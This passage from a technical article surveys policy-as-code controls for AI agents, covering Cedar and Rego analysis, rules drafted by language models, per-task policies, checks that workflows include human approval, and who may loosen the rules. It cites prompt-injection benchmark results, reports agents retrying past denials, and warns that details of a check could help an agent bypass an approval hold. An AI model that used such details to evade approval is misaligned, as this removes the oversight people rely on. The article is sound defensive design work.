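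An author can still get a similar result for a small Rego policy by treating each difficult check as a yes or no. When a call names a removal tool, the deletion policy depends on three such facts: whether the database is a test copy, whether someone has approved the call and whether the company must keep the database. The author can test all eight combinations. The policy should deny the four in which the company must keep the database, hold the one in which all three answers are no, and allow the other three. These tests cover the logic that combines the facts, but not the code that establishes them.

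### What Cedar's analysis can't prove

The same limit applies to Cedar. Its compiler treats `approval == "valid"` as a property of the request. If the interceptor writes "valid" because Tom approved deleting a different database, the proof still holds and the agent deletes `orders-prod`.

The schema can contain the mistake. In the music example, a schema might give each user a role such as "band member". A rule that lets band members download the album would then let members of any band download it. Vatsa and colleagues note that no later check can detect this mistake, so a reviewer has to catch it in the schema.

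Their checks also cover only the actions that the written requirements mention. If the requirements cover databases but not backups, the checks miss a permit for `delete_backups`. For a rate limit, the check confirms only that the rule names a counter and a threshold. Because Cedar evaluates each request alone, its analysis can't show that an approval can be used only once.

### Rules written by language models

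An organisation with a long written policy may want a language model to translate it into rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a method in which a model drafts Cedar rules from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the policy documents. A program rejects drafts that have syntax errors, don't fit the schema, contradict each other or can never apply. A second language model compares the draft with the original text, and the first model revises it.

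Mondl and colleagues tested this on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Another team had already coded 23 of those rules by hand. Of 300 recorded runs with the 23 rules in force, the generated rules would have blocked a further 167, including 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues interpret this as wider coverage of the policy, which is plausible. But they didn't measure whether agents could still do useful work, and blocking nearly every run that tried to change a record could also mean the rules are far too strict. Some of the generated rules also came from the other team's code rather than the policy text.

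In AutoCedar, the system of Vatsa and colleagues, a reviewer approves each condition the policy must meet. The reviewer, who may be a person or another model, sees the condition in plain English beside the sentence it came from. The system computes the floors and ceilings from the approved conditions, and a language model then writes the policy. If a check fails, the language model receives the counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the rules.

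With ready-made targets, the system produced a passing policy for all 221 benchmark tasks. On a subset of 100 tasks, it succeeded on 94 with only the compiler's ordinary messages and on all 100 with the added guidance. A harder test used 200 written requirements, each with a reference policy that the system never received. The system's policy permitted exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

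The system returned a policy in 197 of those cases, so 19 policies passed its checks but still differed from the reference. Presumably the approved target was wrong or left something unspecified. The proof shows only that the policy matches the target, so a person should review and approve the target for database deletion.

NOMOS uses simpler checks, with no solver. A language model extracts candidate rules from a policy, and ordinary code compares them with the list of tools and their arguments. For an airline's policy, the model wrongly required the customer's confirmation for eight read-only tools, so the agent would have needed approval just to check a flight's status. The same mistake in the maintenance agent's rules would send Tom a request every time the agent listed the databases. The code fixes this kind of mistake by limiting confirmation rules to tools that change something.

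A retail rule was worse because it blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login, so the agent could never have used any of them. Yu and colleagues found structural faults like these in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer.

After these repairs, the rules greatly reduced violations among calls that changed something:

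| | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% |

The airline agent also made only a third as many changes, though it completed somewhat more of its tasks. In retail, 13 of the 40 remaining violations came from one tool, which changes a customer's address. The compiled confirmation rule didn't cover that tool. Leaving `delete_backups` off the list of removal tools would be the same error.

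The policy's wording left unclear whether one "yes" from the customer covers a single change or a whole batch that the agent has announced, and no compiler could resolve that ambiguity. The unprotected airline agent broke the rules in 66.3% of its changes if each change needs its own confirmation, but in 36.8% if one confirmation covers the batch. The owner of a sign-off policy has to decide what one approval covers before anyone translates the policy.

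AWS gives similar advice for its Dogwood translator, such as stating whether a rule counts attempts or only completed calls. The translator sets aside sentences that Dogwood can't express, and somebody has to read them because nothing enforces those requirements yet.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a solver. The system reduces each tool call to a fixed set of facts, such as where an argument came from and whether a required approval is still outstanding. The model proposes rules, and the solver searches for any combination of facts that the rules would handle unsafely. Each counterexample is sent back so the rules can be repaired. Once the solver's queries find no more counterexamples, an administrator reviews the rules and the system freezes them.

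On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which planted text is meant to redirect agents, attacks succeeded in 3.6% to 11.1% of runs without a defence, depending on the model, and in at most 0.7% with ActGov. The effect on ordinary tasks varied. With one model, the share completed fell from 76.7% to 60.0%, and to 10.0% with rules developed on a different benchmark, because those rules blocked almost everything unfamiliar. A language model also supplies some of the facts the solver uses, and the solver can't detect errors in them.

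### Denials that go back to the agent

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a new policy for each task from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent reads anything that an attacker could have planted. For a request to refund last week's payment, the policy might let the agent list the transactions and then send money only to a sender in that list and only in an amount that appears there. The conditions are ordinary Python code that runs when a call arrives, so the policy can be very specific, but a solver can't readily analyse it in advance.

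When Sapien denies a call, it tells the agent which condition failed instead of asking the user, because asking would shift the work of enforcement onto a person. Results on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and software tasks, support this choice for routine work. Sapien blocked an average of 2.16 calls per task, so if every block went to a person, an organisation running 100 such tasks a day would have to review about 216 requests. The agent got past 84% of the blocks within one retry.

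The agent recovered far less often on a benchmark of shorter tasks, where an allowed call followed 17 of 54 denials. Most of those denials blocked an action that changed something and had no substitute. Deleting `orders-prod` is such an action. If the organisation wants it deleted, retrying won't help, and a person has to approve the deletion.

A per-task policy also doesn't check whether the user's request is itself a mistake. If Maria asks the agent to delete the wrong database, the deletion is within the task, so Sapien has no basis for blocking it. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest putting a separate confirmation policy after Sapien. Whether an action needs confirmation depends on how reversible it is and how much risk the user accepts, and neither can be determined from the request.

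That combination suits the maintenance agent. Sapien would send ordinary mistakes back to the agent, and Tom would see only destructive calls that fit the task. Sapien returns the source code of the failed condition, which helps an agent correct an argument. But for a call that needs sign-off, the agent should receive only a notice that approval is pending, because details of the check could help the agent bypass it.

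### Workflows without a human step

Some agents follow a workflow that a developer has drawn up as a graph of steps. Xavier and colleagues extract this graph from the code of four common agent toolkits and look for missing human approval. Their simpler check asks whether the workflow has a human step anywhere. That isn't enough, as this example shows:

```
start -> inspect -> human_review -> delete_database
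start -> inspect -> delete_database
```

The workflow contains a review, but the second route skips it. A stricter, optional check removes every human step from the graph and tests whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool. Here it can, so the check fails and someone can look at the route.

The second route may be legitimate if the agent takes it only for test copies. The check ignores such conditions and treats every branch as possible. The researchers haven't measured how many false alarms this causes. A developer could avoid the problem by giving test databases their own deletion tool, with credentials that don't work in production.

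Ten of the 18 workflows in the paper's test had no human step. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves to include typical mistakes, and some of the ten arguably didn't need a review, so the result doesn't show how common the fault is. In LangGraph, one of the four toolkits, the tool identifies a human step by looking for "human" in its name. It would miss a step called `manager_signoff`, and would presumably accept one called `make_human_readable`. An organisation that relies on this check should mark approval steps explicitly. The check also doesn't cover agents that choose their tools freely, or credentials that work outside the workflow.

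### Who may change the rules

These checks do little good if the person who finds a hold inconvenient can remove it. That person is usually the agent's builder, who has to make the agent finish its tasks and to whom a hold looks like a fault. Mondl and colleagues report from their field tests that developers turn protections off entirely when the rules are too narrow.

The builder still needs to add restrictions, since they often know best which tools are dangerous. The organisation can keep two layers of rules and combine them as the Rego policy combines its own, so that the more restrictive result wins:

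```
decision(x) = min(organisation(x), builder(x))
```

The builder's layer returns "allow" for any call it doesn't restrict. It can turn an allow into a hold, or a hold into a denial, but it can't release the hold on `orders-prod`. In Cedar, the builder could add forbids, while only a central team could add permits or remove forbids.

A solver can enforce this limit when the two groups share one policy. For each proposed change, Cedar's compiler can check whether the new policy permits only requests that the old one also permitted. If so, the change can go in after the usual tests. If not, the compiler returns a request that the change would newly permit, for the reviewer to judge. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Progent system already uses a solver to sort policy updates into those that narrow permissions and those that widen them. A related rule in their own system lets its language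 model use evidence from attacks to restrict what an agent can do, but never to grant it anything new.

The database owners should decide whether to loosen a rule, and no one should approve their own request. The owners also need to answer quickly, or builders will look for a way around the rules.

Some changes loosen the policy without editing a rule. Someone could mark `orders-prod` as a test copy in the inventory, add a name to the list of approvers, or introduce a second deletion tool that a broad permit covers but the forbid doesn't. These changes need the same approval as a change to the rules. The checks should run in a pipeline that the builder can't edit, as Xavier and colleagues assume for theirs. A coding agent may propose policy changes, but its account should not be able to merge any.
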